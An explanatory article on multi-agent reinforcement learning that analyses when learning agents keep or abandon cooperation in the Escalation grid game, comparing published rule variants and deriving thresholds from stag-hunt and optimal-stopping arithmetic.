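# Defection incentives in multi-agent reinforcement learning with sparse rewards and growing cooperation costs

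## Cooperation between learning agents: the ideas needed

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Much of the field is about cooperation and why agents that would all gain from it often fail to reach or maintain it.

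A small game called Escalation shows the problem simply. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid, and one square lights up. If both step onto it together, each earns a point and a neighbouring square lights up, and so on along the path. If one agent leaves the path, the episode (one full play of the game) ends, and the partner receives a penalty proportional to the number of joint steps so far. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained pairs of agents on this game and several related games.

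Both agents receive a reward for each step they continue together and nothing for leaving. However, the penalty an agent takes if its partner leaves grows with the number of joint steps. After ten joint steps, the next one is still worth one point, but with a penalty multiplier of 0.9, an agent whose partner leaves now loses nine. An agent that is unsure of its partner may therefore do better to leave first. The partner has the same reason to leave, which gives the first agent more reason for doubt.

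### Games, policies and learning rules

The usual formal model is a Markov game, or stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. In Escalation, an action is a move in one of four directions, and a state holds the agents' two positions, the lit square, and the streak length L, which is the number of consecutive joint steps so far. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that bears on what comes next. L has to be part of the state because two boards that look identical can carry very different penalties.

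A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, usually expressed as probabilities. One policy is to step onto the lit square with probability 0.95 while the streak is below five, and to step away otherwise. Cooperation is a property of policies rather than single moves, as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). For example, whether a step to the left is cooperative or selfish depends on where the lit square is.

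The return is the sum of an agent's rewards from some moment on, and training aims to maximize its expected value. Three joint steps worth one point each give a return of 3. Most work also applies a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the same three steps are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations of γ. Either γ is the weight on later rewards, or 1 − γ is the chance that the game ends after each step. Under the second interpretation, no step is known in advance to be the last, which matters for cooperation.

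In independent learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. If a partner walks off half the time, an independent learner learns only that lit squares give a penalty half the time. Its learning rule doesn't represent a partner whose behaviour might change. But the partner is learning too, so the environment keeps changing for both agents, which is called non-stationarity.

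This does not by itself rule out cooperation. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging task on an 11-by-11 grid where one of two items can be collected only when both agents are present. Independent learners reached the best joint behaviour sooner than a central learner controlling both agents, which had 36 joint actions to try in each state, while each independent learner had 6. In that task, though, an agent that waits alone at the item loses only time.

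Self-play sometimes means only that all agents run the same learning algorithm, each with its own policy. In a narrower sense, it means that one policy trains against itself, as when a single neural network controls both agents in Escalation.

Policy gradient methods change the policy directly. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure as a loop. The current policies play each other, and the results give an estimate of how each agent's expected reward would change if its policy changed slightly. Each policy then moves a small way in the direction that raises its own agent's reward. If an agent takes the joint step 60% of the time and those steps have lately earned more than the alternative, the next update might raise that share to 61%.

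### Fear and greed

Two classic single-decision games separate the reasons an agent can have to defect, that is, to end or refuse joint action while its partner continues. The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters are tracking a stag when a hare runs past, and each must decide whether to hold position or grab the hare. It is also called the assurance game (Long, 2019, *Escaping the State of Nature*), and the name fits because a hunter who could be sure the others were staying would stay too.

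Leibo and colleagues use the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to the agent that chooses the row.

| Stag hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (hunt the stag) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect (take the hare) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Researchers conventionally write the four payoffs as R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector, and T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator. Fear is the inequality P > S, meaning that defecting against a defector is better than cooperating with one. Greed is the inequality T > R, meaning that exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one. Both terms describe only payoffs, not an agent's inner life.

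In the stag hunt, fear is present because P (1) is greater than S (0), but greed is absent because T (3) is less than R (4). The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs except that T is 4 and R is 3, so both fear and greed are present.

That swap changes whether an agent's best choice depends on what its partner is likely to do. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, so defecting earns 1 more whatever p is. Convincing an agent that its partner will cooperate therefore gives it a reason to cooperate in the stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

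Escalation is a stag hunt type of game, because an agent that leaves a willing partner gives up a point and gains nothing. In some other games with rising costs, an agent gains by leaving, so a result from one kind of game may not apply to the other.

### How sure of its partner an agent must be

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The prisoner's dilemma's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both agents would do better by cooperating. In the version in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025), each agent loses 3 if both defect but only 1 if both cooperate. If the same two agents play many rounds, cooperation can be supported by policies that react to past moves, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that the stag hunt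 doesn't need such policies, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium of a single round.

Cooperation in the stag hunt is difficult because taking the hare is also an equilibrium. A third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise, is so unstable that Peysakhovich and Lerer set it aside. The hunting equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives both agents a higher payoff than taking the hare. Whether learning agents reach it depends on how confident each must be that the other will hunt too.

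Write h for the payoff when both hunt, c for playing safe while the partner hunts, m for both playing safe, and g for hunting alone. A game counts as a generalised stag hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting is worth the risk when ph + (1 − p)g is at least pc + (1 − p)m. Solving for p gives the critical belief, the lowest probability of the partner's cooperation at which cooperating is worth it:

p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g))

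The numerator is what an agent loses by hunting alone instead of playing safe. The other term in the denominator, h − c, is what the agent gains by hunting with a willing partner.

The stag hunt above becomes riskier if hunting alone has a payoff of −10 instead of 0. In Tang and colleagues' example, each agent gets 4 if both hunt and 1 if both play safe, while an agent that defects on a hunter gets 3 and the lone hunter gets −10. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting has an expected payoff of 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10, and playing safe has one of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The two are equal when 12p = 11, so p* = 11/12, or about 0.92. An agent that is 90% sure its partner will hunt should still play safe, for an expected 2.8 against 2.6.

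Before the change, p* was 1/2. The change lowered the payoff for hunting alone but left the payoffs in the two equilibria the same. Hunting alone occurs in neither equilibrium, but its payoff affects how hard the better equilibrium is to reach. A penalty that grows during play also changes p*.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average when the partner is equally likely to take either action. With the −10 payoff, hunting at even odds earns −3 and playing safe earns 2, so the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, this is equivalent to p* being above 1/2. Usage varies between sources. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper reverses the test, though the main text states it correctly, and Albrecht and colleagues use a looser definition based on the higher guaranteed minimum payoff. In the original table, where the lone hunter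 gets 0, the looser definition picks the hare, while the two choices tie at even odds.

Peysakhovich and Lerer use a simple model of learning to explain why p* matters so much. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, plays the best reply to it, and then updates the belief towards what its partner did. If both beliefs start above p*, both agents hunt, the beliefs rise, and hunting becomes entrenched. If both start below p*, neither agent hunts, the beliefs fall, and both continue not to hunt.

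Policy gradient has the same threshold, even though its agents hold no explicit beliefs. With the −10 payoff, if the partner hunts with probability q, a small increase in an agent's own probability of hunting changes its expected reward at the rate 12q − 11. Against a partner that hunts half the time, the rate is −5, which pushes the agent strongly towards the hare. If each agent's initial hunting probability is chosen uniformly at random, both start below 11/12 with probability 121/144 (84%), and whenever they do, both end up choosing the hare.

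Even an established partnership has little margin for error here. Learning agents usually keep taking some random actions to explore. A partner whose policy is to hunt, but which picks between its two actions at random one time in five, hunts 90% of the time, which is just below the threshold.

### Sparse reward

Agents often get no chance to learn how much reward cooperation brings, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. A sparse reward is one that random behaviour rarely reaches, so most experience carries no signal about how to get it.

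Suppose two untrained agents have just completed a joint step in Escalation and now choose among four directions at random. Both pick the lit square with probability 1/16, and they complete three joint steps in a row with probability 1/4096. Each agent has a 3/16 chance of stepping onto the lit square alone, so for every joint success it learns from, it also learns from about three steps onto the lit square that its partner did not match.

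Peysakhovich and Lerer studied a grid version of the stag hunt in which the stag runs away from the agents. The agents never learned to hunt, because random exploration hardly ever put both of them on the stag at the same moment. Joint hunting was still the better equilibrium, but the agents almost never experienced it, which is a different failure from trying cooperation and giving it up. There has been little research on this failure. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, called sparse and delayed rewards a relatively unexplored area of the multi-agent field.

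### Two meanings of "stop"

When agents do cooperate and then stop, the word can refer to two quite different events.

Cooperation can end at a planned point within an episode. Escalation has many equilibria in which both agents continue a streak to a certain length and then stop. If the partner's policy is to leave after eight joint steps, the best response is to leave then too, because staying earns only the penalty. Both agents therefore stop at the same step, which is a joint exit. This can happen without any fault in the learning, and the policies may be stable, but a pair that continued to twelve steps would earn four more points each.

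Knowing which step is the last can also lead agents to plan to stop cooperating, which Albrecht and colleagues call an end-game effect. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, a partner cannot reciprocate cooperation in the last round because no round follows it.

The other event is a loss of cooperation over training, in which agents cooperate in early episodes but no longer do so thousands of episodes later. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found this in language models, which start out cooperative because of their earlier training. They trained several open models on three two-player games, with each agent trained on its own reward. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall the textbook answer. In all three games, average rewards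 fell to the level of greedy play.

Leibo and colleagues had seen a similar drift in much smaller networks. Their agents gathered apples and could use a beam to knock each other out of the game temporarily. When learning changed how often agents fired over 40 million training steps, they almost always fired more.

In both studies, an agent could gain by exploiting its partner. The studies are therefore good evidence that independent learning erodes cooperation when greed is present, but much weaker evidence about games like Escalation, where the only incentive to defect is fear. In the belief model, a pair that has settled above p* stays there unless something, such as a run of exploratory moves, pushes it below.

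The two kinds of stopping are easy to confuse in reported results. An average streak of eight could come from a settled pair that stops together at step eight in every episode, or from a pair whose streaks used to reach twenty and are still getting shorter. Telling them apart requires the streak lengths from earlier in training as well as the final average.

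## The Escalation game and its versions

The exact rules of Escalation determine how long a streak can grow and what an agent loses when the streak breaks. Researchers have changed these rules several times since Peysakhovich and Lerer introduced the game in 2017, often without drawing attention to the changes.

### The original rules

Escalation was one of three grid games in which two agents do best by cooperating, but an agent that cooperates alone can lose out. It is the only one of the three in which this loss grows during play. In Markov Stag Hunt, an agent that meets the stag alone loses a fixed number of points. In Harvest, an agent that waits for a plant to ripen may see its partner pick it early.

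An episode goes like this:

1. One square of the five-by-five grid lights up. At each time step, both agents move at once, one square up, down, left or right.
2. Each joint step onto the lit square gives both agents 1 point, adds 1 to the streak length L (which starts at 0) and moves the light to an adjacent square.
3. If one agent breaks the streak, the other receives a penalty of k × L, where k is the penalty multiplier, and the game ends.

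L is 0 before the first joint step, so an agent that reaches the light alone at that point loses nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer capped episodes at 50 steps, included L in the agents' observations, and varied k to make the game more or less risky.

They also point out that Escalation differs in structure from Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest. In those two games, the only joint policies that matter are always hunting (or waiting for the plants) and never doing so. In Escalation, the agents can stay together for two steps, or three, or ten, and each additional step brings a larger reward and a greater risk. Escalation can therefore show partial cooperation, such as a pair that reliably reaches five steps and stops.

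Peysakhovich and Lerer published a two-page version of the paper in 2018 at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. It gives the same rules but omits the parameters, which are in the longer paper.

### One episode in numbers

Suppose two agents have completed six joint steps. Each has 6 points, L is 6, and the light has just moved. One agent follows it, and the partner steps somewhere else.

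| | Abandoned agent, k = 0.9 | Abandoned agent, k = 1.5 | Agent that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from six joint steps | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty | −5.4 | −9 | 0 |
| Final total | 0.6 | −3 | 6 |

If both had followed the light, each would have had 7 points. The 5.4 or 9 points lost to the penalty go to nobody.

An agent abandoned after L joint steps finishes with L − kL, or (1 − k)L, while an agent that never goes near the light scores 0. An abandoned agent therefore does better than one that never cooperated if k is below 1, and worse if k is above 1. The two published multipliers, 0.9 and 1.5, cover both cases. At k = 0.9, the abandoned agent keeps a tenth of its earnings however long the streak was. At k = 1.5, its total gets worse as the streak grows, and a streak of 20 leaves it with −10.

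That comparison covers the whole episode, though. An agent choosing its seventh step already has 6 points, and it now gains 1 or loses 5.4 (or 9), depending on what its partner does.

Discounting changes these totals slightly. The original experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. With that value, the abandoned agent's return, counted from the first joint step, is about 0.77 at k = 0.9 and −2.62 at k = 1.5. The agent that left gets about 5.85.

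### Escalation Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer built a second version out of Pong, the Atari game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. In ordinary Pong, a player scores when the other misses. In Escalation Pong, each hit gives both players 1 point, and a miss ends the game and penalises the player who did *not* miss. The penalty is again k × L, with L now counting the hits so far. (Their appendix uses different letters: k for the number of hits and a for the multiplier.)

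The agents learn from the screen, shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels, and from the difference between successive frames, which carries information about the ball's movement. An ordinary Pong screen doesn't show how long a rally has lasted, so Peysakhovich and Lerer added a patch in the centre that brightens as the hits add up. They left out their training software's memory layer because they found it unnecessary, so the agents can judge a rally's length only from the patch.

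Pong also changes the strategic situation because the players now act in turn. Only one of them can miss a given ball, so they cannot both exit at once. The game can stop at random at any moment, and once a rally is under way, a random stop is the only ending in which neither player is penalized.

An agent that expects its partner to miss the next ball can protect itself only by missing its own ball first. After ten hits at k = 0.9, an agent that hits the ball earns 1 point, then loses 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 points if its partner misses, for a net loss of 8.9. If the agent misses instead, it loses nothing and its partner loses 9 points. In the grid version, two wary agents could protect themselves by stepping off at the same time.

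An agent can also miss the ball by accident. New agents have to learn to hit it, and a partner's accidental miss brings the same penalty as a deliberate exit. Escalation Pong therefore tests skill as well as cooperation. The grid game depends less on skill, since following the light takes a single move to an adjacent square.

### Later versions

Most later work on the grid game builds on the version by Tang and colleagues, who adapted two of the three original games in 2021 and set the multiplier k to 0.9 in Escalation. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses their version and keeps k at 0.9. *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu, Guo and Fang, 2022) raises k to 1.5. It also raises the penalty for meeting the monster alone in the companion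 stag hunt from 2 to 10.

Separately, *The Evolution of Trust* (Nesterov-Rappoport, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Drew University, builds directly on the original paper. It includes an open-source implementation of all three grid games for OpenAI Gym and PettingZoo, two standard interfaces between learning programs and the games they play.

| Version | k | Does a break end the game? | What joint exit does | Do agents observe L? | Episode length |
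|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | Varied | Yes | Not described | Yes | At most 50 steps |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.9 | Main text: the light respawns. Appendix: yes | No penalty; play continues | No; a memory component has to track it | 50 steps |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.9 | Yes | No penalty; the game ends | Yes | 50 steps |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 | No; the light respawns at random | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
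| Nesterov-Rappoport | 0.5 by default | No; the streak resets and the light stays put | No penalty; the streak resets and play continues | No | 100 steps |

Tang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happens when an agent steps onto the light alone. In their main text, the agent receives a penalty of 0.9L and the light reappears at a random location, which implies that play continues. In their appendix, the same event ends the game. Both rules can't apply to the same training run, and a reader would have to check their released code to find out which one produced the results.

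Suppose the streak of six occurs in a 50-step episode, with the first joint step at step 4 and the break at step 10. If the break ends the game, the agent that left finishes with 6 points, 41 fewer than the 47 each agent would have earned if the streak had never been broken.

Now suppose the light respawns and the pair spends four steps getting back together. They still have time for 36 joint steps, and the agent that left finishes with 42. Leaving cost it 5 points. Under Nesterov-Rappoport's rule it can cost even less. The light doesn't move after a break, so an agent that merely stood still for one step can rejoin its waiting partner on the next, one point poorer. (All of this assumes that the partner is still willing to cooperate.)

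Whether play continues also matters for the abandoned agent. If the game ends, its 0.6 or −3 is final. If play continues, it can earn back a penalty of 5.4 in six more joint steps. Letting play continue therefore reduces the loss from both leaving and being left, and it isn't clear from the rules alone which effect matters more to a learning agent.

Joint exit raises a similar problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer don't say what happens when both agents leave at once. Read literally, their rule could penalise both, since each has broken the streak. But the equilibria they describe, in which both agents stop at the same step, fit more naturally with no penalty for leaving together.

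Agents face no penalty for leaving together under either Zhou and colleagues' rules or Tang and colleagues' rules, but the game continues afterward only under the latter. A pair that always leaves together after eight joint steps earns 8 points per episode under Zhou and colleagues' rules. Under Tang and colleagues' rules, if the same pair takes four steps to regroup each time, it can fit four such streaks into 50 steps and earn at least 32 points.

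This affects how to interpret the usual measurements, such as the total number of cooperation steps per episode, which Tang and colleagues plot. If a break or a joint exit ends the game, that total is the length of a single streak. If play continues, a total of 40 could be one streak of 40 or eight streaks of five, and only the pair of agents with the streak of 40 would have faced a large penalty.

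The versions also differ in what the agents can see. Zhou and colleagues give each agent L and the positions of itself, its partner and the light, seven numbers in all. Tang and colleagues give only the positions, so the agents have to learn to keep track of the streak themselves, using an added gated recurrent unit, a network component that carries information from one step to the next.

Nesterov-Rappoport includes L in the observations when describing the original rules, but the code leaves it out. Agents get either the coordinates or an image, and the image shows only whether a streak is under way. An agent without memory can't follow a policy such as "leave after eight" in this version, because it can't tell a streak of 8 from a streak of 30.

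A smaller difference is that Zhou et al. and Nesterov-Rappoport add a fifth action, staying put, which makes a streak harder to continue by luck. For two agents acting at random, the chance of another joint step falls from 1/16 to 1/25.

Nesterov-Rappoport's code can also pair one learning agent with a scripted partner that either heads for the light or moves at random. The light-seeking partner never abandons a streak, so any break is caused by the learner. Pairing an agent that fails at Escalation with this partner would help show whether the agent is responding to an unreliable partner or hasn't learned to follow the light.

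These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of k in the published results. Liu and colleagues used a higher multiplier than Zhou and colleagues, but they also let play continue after a break, so a difference in how long their agents cooperate could come from either change or from the different learning algorithms. Nesterov-Rappoport labels the thesis's Escalation run "low risk" without giving its multiplier, which may or may not be the default of 0.5. The clearest evidence on k comes from experiments that vary it while holding the other rules fixed, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did.

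## How a growing penalty changes the decision to continue

After every joint step in Escalation, each agent decides whether to follow the light again or stop. Only the streak length L changes between these decisions, and the size of the penalty changes with it. The arithmetic is simplest under the rules of Zhou and colleagues, in which any break ends the game, both agents observe L, and leaving together carries no penalty. The thresholds and limits below are derived from those rules, not measured in trained agents. They show which choice would earn more reward for an agent that knew the rules and had a definite estimate of its partner's reliability. A learning agent starts without knowing the rules or having such an estimate.

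### One choice at each streak length

The points an agent already has are the same whichever way it decides, so they drop out of the comparison. Counting only the next step, the agent's payoffs after L joint steps are:

| | Partner continues | Partner stops |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | −kL |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

In the notation of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for continuing together (R) is 1, the payoffs for leaving a willing partner (T) and for both leaving (P) are 0, and the payoff for being left (S) is −kL. There is no greed, which would require T to exceed R. An agent that leaves a willing partner always gives up a point, plus whatever the pair would have earned afterwards. Fear, the gap between P and S, equals kL. With k = 0.9, it is 0.9 after one joint step and 9 after ten. The growing penalty therefore increases the fear of being left without making it more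 rewarding to leave a willing partner.

Even on the last step of a 50-step episode, continuing with a willing partner still earns 1 and leaving earns 0. Escalation therefore lacks the end-game effect of the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gains by defecting in the final round.

Leibo and colleagues define R, T, P and S as long-run returns from a particular state, so a single game can contain many payoff tables. Escalation contains one for each value of L. At L = 0 there is no penalty, so an agent risks nothing by stepping onto the light. From L = 1 onwards, every table is a stag hunt, and each is riskier than the one before.

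### Why every length can be a stopping point

In the earlier example, the partner stops after eight joint steps. An agent that leaves after five gets 5 points, and one that stops at eight gets 8. If the agent tries for a ninth step, it is left alone on the light and finishes with 0.8 points at k = 0.9, or −4 at k = 1.5. Its best reply is to stop at eight too, and the same is true for the partner.

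The same argument works for any number of steps n, not just eight. Against a partner that stops at n, stopping earlier at j earns only j points, and continuing past n earns (1 − k)n, which is less than n for any positive k. Both agents continuing for n steps and then stopping is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every n up to the length of the episode. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks later rewards without making any of them negative. Peysakhovich and Lerer pointed out this family of equilibria when they introduced the game, and Tang et al. and Liu et al. describe it for their own versions.

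These equilibria don't depend on empty threats. Even if the pair reached nine steps, stopping would still be the best reply to a partner that stops, because an agent that continued alone would lose 8.1 points at k = 0.9. The equilibrium at n = 0, in which neither agent approaches the light, is weaker because an agent that went to the light anyway would lose nothing.

Both agents prefer the equilibrium with the largest n, because each earns n points, but neither can move the pair from eight to nine by itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer also studied a five-player game with a similar structure, the weak-link game. Each player loses points for its own effort, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so any shared level of effort is an equilibrium. A player that exceeds the others by one unit wastes that unit, whatever the level. In Escalation, an agent that goes one step further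 than its partner loses kL, so the penalty for the same mistake grows the longer the pair has cooperated.

Trained agents can reach many members of this family. Zhou and colleagues trained a series of policies on Escalation, requiring each new one to differ from its predecessors. Ten rounds of training produced 7.7 distinct equilibria on average. An evolutionary method that sorted policies by the number of joint steps found ten, although they noted that many of its policies had not fully converged. Both methods deliberately search for variety, so these counts don't indicate how many joint steps an ordinary learner would settle on.

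### How sure of its partner an agent must be

Let p be the probability that the partner continues. If only the next reward counts, continuing is worth p − (1 − p)kL on average, and stopping is worth 0. Setting the two equal gives the critical belief:

p*(L) = kL / (kL + 1)

At k = 0.9, p* is 0.47 after one joint step, 0.64 after two, 0.82 after five and 0.90 after ten. It keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it. (An agent that also values its partner's reward has a lower threshold.)

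Once kL exceeds 1, stopping becomes risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice if the partner is equally likely to continue or stop. This happens after two joint steps at k = 0.9 and after one at k = 1.5. An untrained partner that picks at random among the five actions follows the light a fifth of the time, which is below the threshold for continuing from the first joint step at either value of k.

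A theorem by Tang and colleagues implies that policy gradient fails if both agents' random starting policies fall below p*, as it does in the stag hunt with the −10 payoff. The chance that the pair learns to continue at length L is therefore at most 1 − p*². At k = 0.9, this bound is 59% at L = 2, 33% at L = 5 and 19% at L = 10. These figures indicate how the difficulty grows, but they are not predictions, because they treat each length as a separate game with its own new policy, while a real network shares what it learns across lengths.

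In experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that average payoffs changed smoothly with risk in Escalation but not in Markov Stag Hunt or Harvest. They attribute this to Escalation's range of possible streak lengths, which allows greater risk to shorten cooperation without eliminating it.

Counting only the next reward makes continuing look worse than it is, because a partner that stays now may stay for many more steps. Suppose the agent is choosing between two plans, stopping at L or going on to some greater length M, and the partner is following one of the same two plans. If both go on, each finishes with M points. An agent that stops at L finishes with L whatever its partner does, and one that goes on alone finishes with (1 − k)L. The formula for p* then gives

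p* = kL / (kL + M − L)

With M = L + 1, this is the one-step threshold again. With M = 50, it gives the agent credit for a full episode of future cooperation:

p* = kL / (kL + 50 − L)

| Joint steps so far (L) | Next reward only, k = 0.9 | Next reward only, k = 1.5 | Full future, k = 0.9 | Full future, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
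| 5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

After five joint steps at k = 0.9, an agent that looks only at the next reward needs to be 82% sure that its partner will cooperate, while one that expects all 45 remaining steps needs to be only 9% sure. The second agent's threshold doesn't pass 50% until L = 27. It rises because the penalty grows and less future reward remains. On the final step, the two agents' thresholds are equal.

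The full-future figures assume that the pair makes its first joint step immediately. If the pair doesn't reach the light until step 4, only 47 joint steps are possible, and p* passes one half at L = 25. With an immediate start, a discount factor of 0.99 also moves this crossing to L = 25.

The stronger assumption in the full-future calculation is that a partner that continues now will continue until the end. The agent is therefore uncertain only about whether the partner will continue now. The calculation does not cover a partner that might fail at any step.

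### A partner that fails at a steady rate

Let e be the probability that the partner fails to continue at any given step, independently of what has happened before. The cause could be a random exploratory move or a lapse in an imperfect policy. Continuing at length L then gains 1 point with probability 1 − e and loses kL with probability e. The expected gain is (1 − e) − ekL, so the agent should continue while

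L ≤ (1 − e) / (ek)

At k = 0.9, the limit is about 110 if the partner fails 1% of the time, 21 if it fails 5% and 10 if it fails 10%. An episode lasts only 50 steps, so it never reaches the first limit.

Looking only one step ahead is optimal here, even when dozens of steps remain. The expected gain from a step falls by ek every time the streak grows, so once it is negative it stays negative, and no later step can make up for the loss. Mathematicians call a stopping problem of this kind monotone, and a classical theorem shows that looking one step ahead is optimal in the monotone case. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (Ano, 2026) restates and extends this theorem.

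Christensen and Irle (2017), in *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems*, discuss the well-known burglar's problem. A burglar adds to a pile of loot with each theft but loses the whole pile if arrested. If the average haul is a and the chance of escape is p, the burglar should retire once the loot reaches ap/(1 − p). Escalation with k = 1 is the same problem, with each theft worth one point and a chance of escape of 1 − e. At k = 0.9, the burglar would keep a tenth of the loot after an arrest, and at k = 1.5 the burglar would lose all of it and also pay a fine.

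Christensen and Irle also note that the one-step rule in a monotone problem is optimal for every time horizon. An agent with a streak of 12 and a partner that fails 10% of the time should stop whether five steps remain or 38. The discount factor doesn't change the limit either, because the possible point and the possible penalty arrive at the same step.

The full-future threshold and the stopping rule differ because they describe different kinds of doubt about the partner. After ten joint steps at k = 0.9, the threshold is only 0.18, yet under the stopping rule a partner that continues 90% of the time is barely reliable enough. If an agent is 90% sure that its partner will stay to the end, then once the partner continues for one more step, the remaining steps are safe. But if the partner has a separate 10% chance of failing at every step, it will complete another 40 steps only 1.5% of the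 time. Against that partner, an agent that continues from step ten to the end of the episode scores about 7.4 points less, on average, than one that stops at ten.

Over a whole streak starting from L = 0, stopping at ten earns an average of 3.7 points with this partner, and never stopping earns 1.1. At k = 1.5, the limit falls to six. Stopping there earns an average of 2.7 points, while never stopping loses 4.1. A learner that keeps cooperating with a slightly unreliable partner can therefore do worse than one that never cooperates, but only when k is high enough for the penalties to outweigh the points.

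Unreliability also removes the longer equilibria from the family. With perfectly reliable agents, a pair can settle on any length up to 50. If each agent fails 5% of the time at k = 0.9, a pair can still settle on stopping at 22, because the last step, taken at L = 21, is just worth taking. It can't settle on 30, because both agents would do better to leave earlier. The 50-step equilibrium remains only if each agent fails less than about 2.2% of the time at k = 0.9, or 1.3% at k = 1.5. Even a partner with a failure rate of 2.2% will complete all 50 steps in only about a third of episodes.

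### A constant penalty for comparison

If the penalty were a fixed number c, continuing would be worth (1 − e) − ec. This value doesn't depend on L, so at every length the agent should continue if e is at most 1/(1 + c) and stop otherwise.

A constant penalty of 4.5 equals Escalation's penalty at L = 5 with k = 0.9. The table gives the longest streak at which another step is still worthwhile.

| Partner's failure rate per step | Linear penalty, k = 0.9 | Linear penalty, k = 1.5 | Constant penalty of 4.5 |
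|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 66 | No limit |
| 5% | 21 | 12 | No limit |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | No limit |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | Never worthwhile |

The partner's reliability determines whether to cooperate at all if the penalty is constant, and how long to continue if it grows linearly. Under a linear penalty, any fixed failure rate above zero puts a finite limit on how long cooperation is worthwhile, and when failures are rare, halving the rate roughly doubles that limit. If a game's designer stopped the penalty from growing once cooperation reached a certain length, the constant case would apply from that point on.

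Liu and colleagues used both kinds of game. In their ten-round stag hunt, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate, an agent that defects gets 1 whatever its partner does, and a lone cooperator loses 10. Taking each round on its own, p* is 11/12, or about 0.92, in every round. In their version of Escalation, with k = 1.5, the one-step p* starts at 0.60 and doesn't pass 11/12 until the streak reaches eight. Two agents each 85% sure the other would cooperate would never cooperate in the first game, but in the second they would cooperate for four steps before p* rose above 0.85. This comparison ignores anything the agents might gain or learn from later rounds.

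### Partners whose reliability is unknown or changing

The stopping rule requires a fixed failure rate, e, that the agent knows. If the agent has to estimate e as it goes, every successful step is evidence that the partner is reliable, which can offset the growing penalty.

Suppose the agent initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After L successes, its estimate of the chance of failure at the next step is 1/(L + 2). The estimated gain from continuing is then (L + 1)/(L + 2), and the estimated loss is kL/(L + 2). At k = 0.9, the gain exceeds the loss at every length, so the agent should never stop. At k = 1.5, they are equal at L = 2, so the agent should take at most three joint steps. A linear penalty guarantees a finite limit when the failure rate is known, but not when the agent's estimate of that rate can fall as fast as the penalty grows.

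Looking one step ahead can also give the wrong answer when the agent is still learning about its partner. In a monotone problem, a step that isn't worthwhile now can't become worthwhile later, whatever happens. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) explains that this condition can fail when searchers don't know the distribution of offers. Ano reaches a similar conclusion for trials with an unknown chance of success, where the optimal rule generally has to be worked out backwards from the end.

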